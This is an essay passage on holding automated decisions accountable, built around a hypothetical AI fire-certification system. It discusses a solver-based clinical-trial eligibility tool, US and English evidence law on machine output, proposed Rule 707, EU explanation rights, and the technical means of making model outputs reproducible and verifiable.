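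### Deriving a decision with a solver

Most institutions don't certify theorems, and most of their evidence is in reports and records written in ordinary language. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, an attempt to get some of the benefits of a checker in such cases. VERDICT decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. Language models read the documents, but the decision is made by a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once.

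Take an invented patient with stage III cancer and no kidney test on record, and a trial that requires stage IV cancer and kidney function within a certain range. VERDICT would handle the case in seven steps:

1. Language models turn the trial's criteria into separate conditions, each with a link to its source text, and look for each one in the patient's record. The stage counts as observed. For the kidney test, the model applies a written policy on missing data. If the policy supplies a value, the condition counts as imputed, and otherwise as unresolved.
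2. The solver tests whether the criteria and the recorded facts can all be true together. Stage III contradicts the requirement for stage IV, so the patient is ineligible, and the solver keeps a trace of the derivation.
3. A second kind of solver finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to make the patient eligible. Here it is the stage.
4. The same solver fills in any unresolved conditions in the way most favourable to eligibility and lists these values as assumptions.
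5. For an eligible patient, it finds the smallest set of facts or assumptions that would have to change to make the patient ineligible.
6. VERDICT reports whichever of these sets would reverse the actual decision, under the name of pivotal conditions.
7. A language model writes up the decision, the evidence, the assumptions and the pivotal conditions in plain English.

The solver derives the decision from the listed conditions, so changing the pivotal ones must reverse it. The developers prove this, but only for cases already in formal language. If a model has misread the patient's record in the first step, the solver's decision will follow logically from the wrong facts.

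The developers tested VERDICT on 552 patient–trial pairs from one benchmark and 363 from another. They report F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall when a system accepts the wrong patients or misses the right ones. VERDICT scored 0.900 on the larger set with GPT-4.1, compared with 0.884 for the best system that used only a language model. On the smaller set with GPT-5-mini, the scores were 0.828 and 0.776. Another system that also used a solver scored 0.700 there, so adding a solver does not guarantee better decisions.

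The larger differences were in consistency. Even when the researchers applied the missing-data policy to each condition and gave the ordinary systems the results, those systems reached the decision the policy required in only 71% to 81% of cases. When the researchers edited patients' records to remove the reasons a system had given for rejecting them, the best of the ordinary systems changed its decision 65.0% of the time and the worst 26.6%. These rates are somewhat uncertain, because language models made and screened the edits, and a clinician who audited a sample judged only about 80% of them valid. A clinician also preferred VERDICT's explanations to those of two other systems in 24 of 32 blinded comparisons, with five ties, though the sample was small.

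The researchers traced all 59 cases in which VERDICT, running on GPT-5-mini, disagreed with the smaller benchmark. In 31 of them, it had read the criteria correctly but treated missing information differently from the people who labelled the data. Another 14 arose because the benchmark's labels were looser than strict eligibility. In ten, VERDICT misread the text. The most common problem was therefore a choice about how to interpret missing information, which no solver can settle. The patient records were also synthetic and tidier than those of a real hospital.

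Two features would need to change before a fire regulator could rely on such a design. First, it fills gaps in favour of eligibility. That makes sense when a clinician will review the patient before enrolment, but for a building it would mean that a missing alarm test did not block approval, unless the body's policy treated a missing test as a failed one. Second, it finds the pivotal conditions by searching for the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision. If a building must meet ten requirements, failing any one of them should reverse an approval, but the search may return just one of the ten. The developers' experiments also covered only changes from ineligible to eligible, whereas the residents would want to know what should have turned an approval into a refusal.

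### Dividing the fire certificate

The certification body can apply the same division to its own work by asking, for each claim in the certificate, what a simple program could compare. The claims below are invented, but those in a real standard would divide in much the same way.

| Claim in the certificate | What a program can check | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm test is less than twelve months old | The test date against a reference date | Whether the test took place as recorded |
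| Every stairwell door has a dated photograph | The list of doors against the files | Whether the list includes every door |
| The stairs are wide enough | The measured width against a minimum | Whether the inspector measured the narrowest point |
| The doors close properly | Whether the report records a closing test | Whether the test and photographs show how the doors behave in daily use |
| The escape route is adequate | Very little beyond the claims above | Whether these residents could get out of this building in time |

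Even the first row needs care. Suppose the alarm passed its test on 3 March, the inspector visited on 24 February the following year, and the system issued the certificate on 10 March. The test was less than twelve months old at the visit but not when the certificate was issued. A program will correctly check the test's age on either date, but someone who knows what the standard is for has to decide which date counts. It's better for that person to decide once, in writing, than for a language model to decide 10,000 times a year.

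The last row is much harder to check. The body could replace "adequate" with a list of widths and distances, which would make more of the certificate checkable, but it might then approve a building that passes every measurement although half its residents cannot manage the stairs. An alternative, proposed in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026), is to put a Bayesian network between the language model and the decision. This is a diagram of factors, drawn up by experts, with probabilities that specify how each factor bears on the others. It could show that poor lighting matters more where residents are frail, and an objector could challenge that link.

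Leonelli also recognizes that a language model which overlooks a fact might switch off the part of the network that would have detected the omission. He would therefore keep certain core factors active in every case, and for a fire certificate these should surely include the doors. But his framework is a proposal, illustrated with a scenario about welfare benefits, and he says that how to translate language into the network remains unsolved. The language model would still have to judge what a photograph of a door shows.

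A person is the best checker for some of these judgments. A second inspector can push a door and watch whether it closes, which takes a minute and doesn't require knowing how the system works. If the body can send an inspector to every building, it has little need to question the system about doors. Visiting only a sample is still valuable because it shows how often the system is wrong, but it doesn't show which of the unvisited buildings are unsafe.

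### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the decider

Some philosophers would extend this approach to judgments that no program can check. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the transfusion service will test it, which is more convenient than seeing his doctor. This explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk. They argue that tools for explaining an opaque AI system after the event are meant to provide motivating reasons but usually fail to, and that institutions should offer normative reasons instead. A patient placed low in the queue for a kidney deserves a moral argument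 about need, likely benefit and fairness, which people can give without knowing how the software calculated his place.

Robbins suggests that we should demand an explanation of the decision, not of the entity that made it. Doctors already prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because trials have shown that it works. Similarly, appeal judges review the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without investigating what actually motivated her. On this view, the certification body owes the residents a demonstration that their building met the standard, whether or not the system based its decision on the same considerations.

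This is persuasive where the demonstration is available. Nobody should care why a program chose a closure plan that passes the check. But the analogy with appeals helps less with a disputed fire certificate. As Babic and colleagues explain, an American appeal court usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and looks for legal errors. The dispute about the building is mostly over facts, such as whether the doors closed, so a review that accepted the system's findings would leave out what the residents want reviewed.

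Another objection is that a right result may rest on an improper reason. Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that evidence that a trial judge took a bribe would matter on appeal, though they treat this as an extreme exception. The bribed judge may have reached the correct verdict and written an excellent opinion. They also imagine a transparent system for allocating organs that is fair except that it marks down patients who drive red sports cars. They use this example to show that understanding a system does not always increase trust in it, but it also supports the objection. People could discover the fault only by learning what influenced the system's decisions, and a patient who lost his place because of his car might otherwise have received a respectable justification based on his age and health.

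An improper reason for issuing a certificate matters mostly because of what it implies about other certificates. In the invented letterhead case, an inspector who visits one of the 400 buildings and finds everything in order has justified that certificate, however the system arrived at it. The other 399 certificates still need justification, and until somebody visits those buildings, the letterhead is the best reason to doubt them.

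## What the law asks of judges, experts and machines that give findings

Judges write down their reasons for a higher court to review, and in general nobody may question a judge about how she reached her decision. Experts and forensic analysts, by contrast, answer questions in person in court. Someone who cannot check a certificate issued by an AI system may still want to cross-examine the system about its decision, as if it were a judge in the witness box. That would combine two practices that courts keep separate.

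### Judges answer through written reasons

The leading American case on the first practice is *United States v. Morgan* (1941). The Secretary of Agriculture had set the rates that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge, and the agents got permission to question him under oath. Their lawyers asked how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his subordinates. The Supreme Court held that he should never have had to answer. Judges cannot be questioned this way, and the Court thought that officials who decide cases much as judges do deserve the same respect.

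The protection has limits. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a road through a park in Memphis without making formal findings. The government later offered sworn statements explaining the decision, but the Supreme Court dismissed these as "post hoc" rationalisations. It allowed the lower court to question the officials involved if the record did not explain the decision. Officials who had made findings at the time could be questioned only after a strong showing of bad faith.

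In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court rejected an official's stated reason after it had blocked an order for him to testify. The Secretary of Commerce said he had added a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence against this reason came from emails and his staff's testimony, which indicated that he had wanted the question from early on and that his department had looked for another agency to request it. The Court called the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back.

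A certification body might like the same protection for its AI system, but it usually lacks the safeguards that make the protection tolerable for judges. The parties to a lawsuit have put their evidence and arguments to the judge, so they know what she had in front of her, and the loser can often appeal. The tenants in the fire case never appeared before the system and may not know that it passed their building based on a photograph. To provide similar safeguards, the body would have to publish reasons written at the time of approval and let someone with the power to reverse the approval review them. An arbitral award drafted by an AI system is closer to a judge's decision because both sides have put their case, although courts usually review awards only on narrow grounds.

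### Analysts answer in person

In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the prosecution gave the jury three sworn certificates of analysis from a state laboratory to prove that a substance was cocaine, but did not call the analysts. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the analysts were witnesses because they had made their statements for use as evidence, so the defendant was entitled to question them. The certificates did not show which tests the analysts had run, or whether interpreting the results required skill they might have lacked. The majority thought cross-examination could expose an incompetent analyst as well as a dishonest one.

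The dissenting judges worried that analysts would have to spend their time in court instead of the laboratory. The majority replied that defendants often don't want to question the analyst, and that a state can require them to ask in advance. Anyone who wanted fire certificates to be open to questioning could give the same reply. A body that issues 10,000 certificates a year must be ready to answer for any of them, but people will only ever dispute a few.

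Cross-examination does not always work, even on people. A chemist at a state laboratory in Boston reported results for samples she had not tested, and defence lawyers did not expose her when she testified during those years. She later admitted it, and in 2017 the Massachusetts courts dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases connected with her. A confident witness who knows a method can describe it correctly whether or not she used it on the sample, and the main worry about a fluent language model is that it can do the same.

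The Supreme Court has since limited when a colleague can testify in the analyst's place. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), it held that a defendant could insist on questioning the analyst who had certified his blood-alcohol level, and not a substitute who had neither done nor watched the test. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who had tested the drugs no longer worked at the laboratory, so another analyst used her notes and presented the conclusions as his own. The Court held that when an expert passes on an absent analyst's statements to support his opinion, and they support it only if they are true, the prosecution is using them as evidence of their truth. It left the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were the kind of statement to which the right to question the analyst applies.

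Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that proposes changes to the federal rules of evidence. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that lower courts disagree about how far *Smith* goes. Most have decided that a substitute expert may not rely on the absent analyst's report at all, even without disclosing it to the jury. The committee has put off changing the rule on what experts may rely on because it expects the Supreme Court to settle the question soon.

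If the certification body sent its director to explain why the system approved the building, the director would also be a substitute, and a worse one than the second analyst in *Smith*. That analyst could say from experience how such tests work and what the notes meant, while the director could only read out the system's reasons.

The tenants could not use these cases directly. The right of confrontation belongs to defendants in criminal trials, and it is doubtful that it extends to machines. In *Bullcoming*, Justice Sotomayor noted that the Court was not deciding whether a prosecutor could introduce raw output from a machine. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed on a map was not hearsay, because the hearsay rule covers only statements by a person.

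The cases are still a useful guide to what a certifier should have to do. A finding that the stairwell doors closed is a finding of fact, like an analyst's. The people who rely on it could not see it being made, and they should be able to have somebody questioned about it. A decision about whether the escape route is adequate for the residents is more like a judge's, so written reasons and a right of appeal may suit it better. With an automated certifier, questioning is the difficult part, because there is no analyst to call.

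### What cross-examination tests

A human witness may misperceive, misremember, lie or express herself ambiguously. Cross-examination tests for all of these, and with an expert it also tests the method. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that some machine output depends in a similar way on the credibility of its source. She called the corresponding risks "black box dangers": the output may be false by design, the result may be badly expressed, or the analysis may be unsound.

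Questions about perception apply fairly well to machines. A lawyer can ask the inspector how close she stood to the door and whether the corridor light was on. The equivalent facts for the system are the angle and resolution of the photograph, which people can establish without questioning the system. They can also show it a thousand photographs of doors whose condition they already know and count its mistakes, which no court could do with a human witness.

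Memory matters less, because the system can read the same file again, provided that the body has kept it. Courts test a witness's sincerity with an oath, which threatens perjurers with punishment, and by letting jurors watch how the witness behaves under pressure, but neither method works on a machine. False statements by machines have other causes. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. Somebody could similarly adjust a certification system to approve more buildings because the body earns a fee for each certificate. Questioning the engineers and reading their instructions to the system would be a better way to discover this than asking the system whether it is sincere.

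Anybody can ask a language model what it meant by an ambiguous word such as "adequate", but the reply would be another post-hoc explanation, so the model may have less of an advantage over a breathalyser than it seems to.

Roth's substitutes for cross-examination mostly involve testing the machine rather than questioning it. They include rules for its design and operation, disclosure of its earlier outputs on the same subject, access to it before trial, expert evidence about its weaknesses and, in some cases, a requirement of corroboration. She would refocus the constitutional right of confrontation on a meaningful opportunity to impeach a source, wherever that happens. A 2016 murder prosecution in New York showed how this can work. Two computer programs analysed the same DNA evidence, and only one produced a result that incriminated the defendant. The lawyers discovered the disagreement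 by running both programs, without needing an explanation of either result. The court excluded the incriminating result before trial and eventually acquitted the defendant.

### The proposal for Rule 707

American federal courts require proof that expert evidence is reliable. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that her testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that she has reliably applied to the case. These requirements cover any AI tool she used. But if the witness is a technician who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works, he is not giving an expert opinion, so it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies to the program's answer. Furman explains that the committee doubted the hearsay rule would help either, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination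 and "an AI process cannot be cross-examined".

Its solution was a new Rule 707. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) sets out the text published in August 2025, which applied to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. If a human witness giving the same evidence would have had to satisfy Rule 702, the court could admit the machine's output only if it met that rule's four requirements. The text exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

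Fifty-nine written comments arrived by the deadline in February 2026. According to the committee's minutes, only three supported the rule without reservation, 27 wanted revisions and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. The American Association for Justice, for instance, feared that courts would start demanding proof of reliability for location data and surveillance footage that they now admit routinely, as National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports. Others objected that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts. Developers of commercial tools might also refuse to disclose the error rates and training data that a hearing would require.

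The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint, that the proposed rule would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Such commenters worried that a rule on AI evidence offered without an expert might seem to permit parties to do without one.

The US Department of Justice opposed the rule altogether. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, it warned that the rule would "create problems where few problems currently exist". At the committee's meeting on 7 May 2026, its representative said that litigants were not yet presenting AI evidence without experts and that judges could already demand an expert where they needed one. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such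 evidence. She distinguished a program that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or works out relationships between people, which makes the kind of inferences an expert would make. Roth, whom the committee had invited, agreed and said that under the present rules a judge could admit such an inference through an ordinary witness without testing its reliability.

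Owens and Roth seem to have the stronger argument. Even if the problem is still rare, a party with a weak expert has an incentive to offer the printout instead of calling the expert to testify. Nobody at the meeting explained why a conclusion should face less scrutiny because no person is willing to defend it.

The committee considered three redrafts, which differed in when they required an expert. One required an expert to establish reliability before the judge, and another also required an expert at the trial. Members preferred the middle version, under which the party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but a judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. This version replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires reasonable notice to the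 other side. It also exempts facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

Under the draft note that accompanies this version, a judge would usually consider whether the training data were representative of the people or things in the case. The judge would also consider whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether any of the evaluators were independent of the developer. Other considerations are what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent has received the kind of information about the method that a human expert would have to disclose.

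According to the note, if nobody can explain a system, the judge should usually find that the party offering its output has failed to show that the method is reliable. The party can still overcome this by calling an expert on how developers trained the system and proving, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes, so the law would in effect accept a good record in place of an explanation.

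That is sensible for many purposes, and a judge might reasonably admit the fire certificate because of a low error rate. But the rate would not show whether the system was wrong about this building, and it may be the wrong rate for buildings like this one. If the system gives weight to an inspection firm's letterhead, and nearly all the reports in the trials came from good firms, the trials will overstate its accuracy on reports from a careless firm with a familiar name. The question about similar circumstances could expose this only if somebody thought to ask it about letterheads.

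The draft note also acknowledges that an opponent may find it harder to challenge AI output at trial than a human expert's opinion. The opponent can introduce contrary data or her own expert, and can point out that the system has given contradictory outputs. But she cannot cross-examine the system, so the note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable merely because a machine produced it.

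On 7 May the committee decided not to advance the rule or publish the new draft. It arranged for technical experts and lawyers to discuss the draft in the autumn, along with a possible rule on deepfakes (fabricated recordings and images that are hard to detect). In June the Standing Committee, which supervises this one, left Rule 707 for further study, according to National Law Review. By then any version was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

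At the panels in Boston on 15 October 2026, panellists had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). A court would have to make that distinction before it could apply the rule. The revised draft's definition, borrowed from a federal statute, covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. That arguably includes a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales. By 3 November, Overley (2026) was reporting in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

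Even if Rule 707 passes, it will control only what a party may use as evidence in federal court. If the certification body offered its certificate to prove that the building had been safe, it would probably have to show that the system was reliable. The rule would have little effect if residents offered the certificate to prove that the body had made a false statement, because they would not be relying on the system's conclusion. It also would not give a tenant who has not gone to court a right to an explanation.

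### The hearsay alternative and the human user

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes to close the same gap by extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI systems. In his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no federal rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If another person had told the officer this, the hearsay rule would generally keep it out. Under Bellin's proposal, some AI statements would still be admitted through the rule's exceptions, which he thinks would sort good AI evidence from bad surprisingly well.

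Judges already know the hearsay rules, and applying them would require no separate test of whether the output resembles expert opinion. But the committee's objection still has some force. When a court excludes hearsay from a person, the party who wants the evidence can often call that person to testify. An AI system can't be called, so the admission of its output would depend almost entirely on the exceptions. A fire certificate might qualify under the exception for records an organisation makes in the ordinary course of business, unless the opponent showed that the source or the method was untrustworthy. The court would then still have to consider the system's reliability, and the residents would bear the burden of raising doubts about it.

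Lawyers can also question the person who used the AI. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Texas lawsuit over a fatal explosion at a Houston factory in 2020. An engineer retained by 3M as an expert admitted during pretrial questioning that he had used ChatGPT extensively for his report, and his side handed over about 350 pages of his conversations with it. In one request he asked it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury awarded $61.5 million and put 30 per cent of the fault on 3M, though nobody can know how much the conversations contributed to the verdict.

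The request is so damaging because it suggests that the expert chose the conclusion first and looked for reasons afterwards. A lawyer could show this without understanding the model. In a Connecticut case against Shell Oil, a magistrate judge similarly ordered one side to disclose its expert's prompts as part of her method, but the order is on hold until a district judge has reviewed it. The equivalent for a certification body would be the standing instructions it gave its system. If the body instructed the system to resolve doubts in favour of approval, somebody there wrote that instruction, and the residents could question that person under oath. But the instructions may be proper, in which case the director and his staff will not be able to say why the system passed the doors.

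### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a machine was in order at the relevant time unless somebody produces evidence that it was not. Computer records in criminal trials were an exception between 1984 and 1999, when section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required anybody who relied on one to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section. It accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from mistakes in the data that people enter. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the older common-law presumption has applied to these records since then.

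In the same year, the Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches across the United Kingdom. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often demanded the money from the person who ran it. It prosecuted many of these people for theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases that involved Horizon. In 2019 the High Court found that the software had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the others by statute.

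The presumption was only one cause of these convictions. Many defendants pleaded guilty, often to a lesser charge in the hope of avoiding prison. At the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmistress who was jailed in 2010 while pregnant, a Fujitsu engineer testified in person and her own expert challenged the system. In 2021 the Court of Appeal mainly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. The presumption made that failure much more dangerous, because a defendant had to produce some evidence of a fault before the prosecution needed to prove that the system worked, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults.

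The Law Commission's assumption about computer errors looks even weaker for the fire system. When a language model passes a wedged door, the error is neither obvious nor caused by what somebody typed in. The photograph in the file is correct and the approval reads well, so neither would alert a tenant. If a court presumed that the system had worked properly, she would need evidence from inside the body to challenge that presumption.

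In *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021), Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed an intermediate solution. Whoever relies on a computer record would first disclose the system's known errors and how its operators managed them. They would have to prove the record reliable only if this disclosure gave reason for doubt. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases, including on how to define the software that a new rule should cover, so that it would not apply to every text message and digital photograph. Much the same problem of definition stalled Rule 707.

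### European rights to an explanation

The American and English rules matter only once there is a trial, but European law gives some people a right to an explanation without one. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions may ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, decided in February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this right requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor.

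The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible to her. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

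This comes closer than any of the American rules to requiring a faithful explanation. The customer can ask for the principles applied in her own case, so a plausible account of why lenders generally refuse such customers would not be enough. The Court's suggestion about changed data resembles a counterfactual rerun. The company can calculate the effect of a change on a credit score with a fixed list of inputs, but for a model that reads an inspector's report, somebody would first have to decide which of countless possible changes to try.

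The right covers only decisions about individuals that rest on their personal data, although the Court held in the earlier *SCHUFA* case that a credit score can itself be such a decision. The fire certificate is about a building, so the GDPR would probably not help a tenant whose landlord relied on it, however much her safety depended on the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets a person ask an organisation to explain a decision that it based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She has this right only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her, she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, and other EU law does not already give her a right to an explanation.

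The Act limits this right to systems on a list, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Safety certificates for apartment buildings are not on the list, so the tenants could not use the right. A party to an arbitration might be able to, because the list includes systems that help courts, or bodies that resolve disputes out of court, to apply the law to facts. Even where the right applies, the "main elements of the decision" could mean the considerations in the organisation's letter, and the Act does not require anyone to test whether those considerations influenced the system's output.

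The Act also directly regulates some certifiers, called notified bodies. EU governments authorise these organisations to assess products, including certain high-risk AI systems, before they go on the market. If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, Article 44 requires it to suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault in time. The notified body must give reasons for its decision. An appeal procedure must also be available against notified bodies' decisions, including those on certificates they have issued.

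This applies the judge's model to a certifier, with written reasons and an appeal but no questioning in person. It doesn't serve the people who rely on certificates well, because Article 44 requires reasons only when a notified body acts against a certificate, which protects the manufacturer who stands to lose it. Under the same rule, the fire certification body would have to give the building's owner reasons for withdrawing approval, but the rule would not entitle the tenants to the reasons they needed, which were why the building had passed.

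## Keeping the record that questioning needs

When the regulator asks the fire system why it passed a building fourteen months ago, the system has no memory of the case and may be running a different model or following different instructions than it was then. Providers often sell a model under dated names, which refer to fixed versions, and under a general name, which they switch to newer versions from time to time. If the body's software uses the general name, the model can change without anyone at the body noticing. Staff may also have rewritten the standing instructions after a complaint, or loaded a new edition of the fire standard. Questioning the altered system is rather like questioning the second analyst in *Smith v. Arizona*, who worked from a colleague's notes.

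The body therefore has to save every input to the approval and every output at the time. It should keep the files exactly as the model received them. If the software shrank a photograph first, a wedged door visible in the original may have been a smudge in the copy, so the body needs both. Many systems also look things up as they work. The fire system might retrieve three pages of the standard and query a manufacturer's list of recalled doors. The manufacturer may later update that list, so the body must save the reply itself rather than a link. It must also save the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of each token, or fragment of text. The main setting is temperature, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token.

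### Why the same file can produce different answers

Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different outputs for the same input. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,234, rounds this to 1,230, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

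A language model adds long lists of numbers to score each possible next token, and the chip may split these sums into parts and combine the results. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses how to split the sums based on the batch's size. If the body submits a file on a quiet Sunday and again on a busy Monday, the chip may add the same numbers in a different order and produce slightly different scores.

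Usually the same token still ranks first. But if two tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference can reverse their order, and this can change the rest of the output because each token depends on the text before it. In the fire case, the model might write on Sunday that a door "appears closed" and on Monday that it "appears ajar", and then reach opposite verdicts.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traced differing answers to the same prompt mainly to batch size. Many engineers had blamed the chip's parallel processors, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order. The lab's researchers gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102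 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the researchers made the chip add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Both birthplaces are correct, so the experiment is stronger evidence of variation in wording than in decisions. It used one prompt and did not measure how often a yes-or-no verdict changes. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a smaller model and 350 varied requests. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely matched again. A verdict at the end of a long chain of thought is therefore more exposed to this variation than one at the start.

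### What repeatable answers cost

Reruns can serve as a test only if an examiner can tell whether a change in the output came from a changed fact or from a busy server. An exact repeat is also a good check on the record, because if the saved file and settings reproduce the original text word for word, the record is unlikely to lack anything that mattered.

Making answers exactly repeatable slows the server down. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the better of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the method the same month. Gond and colleagues then measured SGLang handling eleven requests at once. It produced 931 tokens a second when all eleven were ordinary requests, but the rate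 for the whole batch fell to about 415 when one of them needed a repeatable answer.

Their alternative lets the model write at full speed, then replays the latest tokens in groups of a fixed size and rewrites from the first mismatch. More than half of the requests needed no rewriting, and only requests that require repeatable answers need the extra work. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding so that the chip always processes batches of the same shape. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from such work that exact reproducibility is a tractable engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

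That seems right, with some conditions. *Vosti* (2026) points out that fixing the chip's arithmetic is not enough if the surrounding software feeds the chip different inputs, for example by reusing a stored part of an earlier calculation. A different chip or software version can also change the result, so the record should name the chip and the software version used. The six approaches that *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists all target text models, but the fire system also reads photographs, so the body would have to confirm that a method covers that part of the calculation too.

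Speed should hardly matter to a body that issues 10,000 certificates a year, or about 27 a day. If it ran the model on its own machine, it could process the buildings one at a time and remove most of the variation in the model's answers. It cannot do this when it buys answers from a provider, because the provider decides which other requests go into the same batch.

### Checking which model a provider ran

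Customers also have to trust that a provider ran the model it named. The provider could save money by quietly running a cheaper version for some requests, and customers could hardly tell from the text. *DiFR* (2025) describes a statistical check for this. A verifier with a trusted copy of the model recalculates how well each token fits the promised version and settings, then checks whether rounding alone could explain the discrepancies. The verifier does not have to reproduce the output exactly. Because the check requires a copy of the model, outsiders could use it for a published model, but only someone with special access could use it for a secret one.

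*EigenAI* (2026) fixes the software and the type of chip in advance, and issues a signed receipt with each answer. Users accept answers by default, and verifiers rerun only those that somebody challenges. This suits certificates because disputes over them are rare.

Cryptographers hope to remove the need for a trusted copy. In the scheme defined in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a provider publishes a short digest that commits it to one model, and later proves that an answer came from that model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets the more ambitious goal of a proof that anybody could check on an ordinary computer. The proof would cover the hidden instructions and hidden chain of thought as well as the visible answer, without revealing the model's weights. Even then, it would tolerate a small share of deviations, below published limits. A body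 choosing a provider today should probably ask for a dated model version and signed receipts, and treat such proofs as a future possibility.

### Proving that nobody rewrote the reasons

A cryptographic hash function is a much simpler tool that can protect the record after the decision. It turns a file of any length into a short string, 64 characters long in the common version, SHA-256. Everyone who applies it to the same file gets the same string, but changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

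On the day it issues a certificate, the body puts the whole record into one file, computes the hash and prints it on the certificate. It also sends the hash to the regulator, who notes the date. After the fire, the regulator computes the hash of the file the body hands over. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the photographs or the stated reasons since the day of issue. The body should include a long random string in the file, because otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short record and test the guess against the published hash.

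The regulator's copy of the hash is essential because, if the body kept the only copy, it could rewrite the file and replace the hash to match. With the regulator holding a copy, the body cannot invent better reasons after a disaster. The Supreme Court dismissed that kind of after-the-fact explanation in *Overton Park*.

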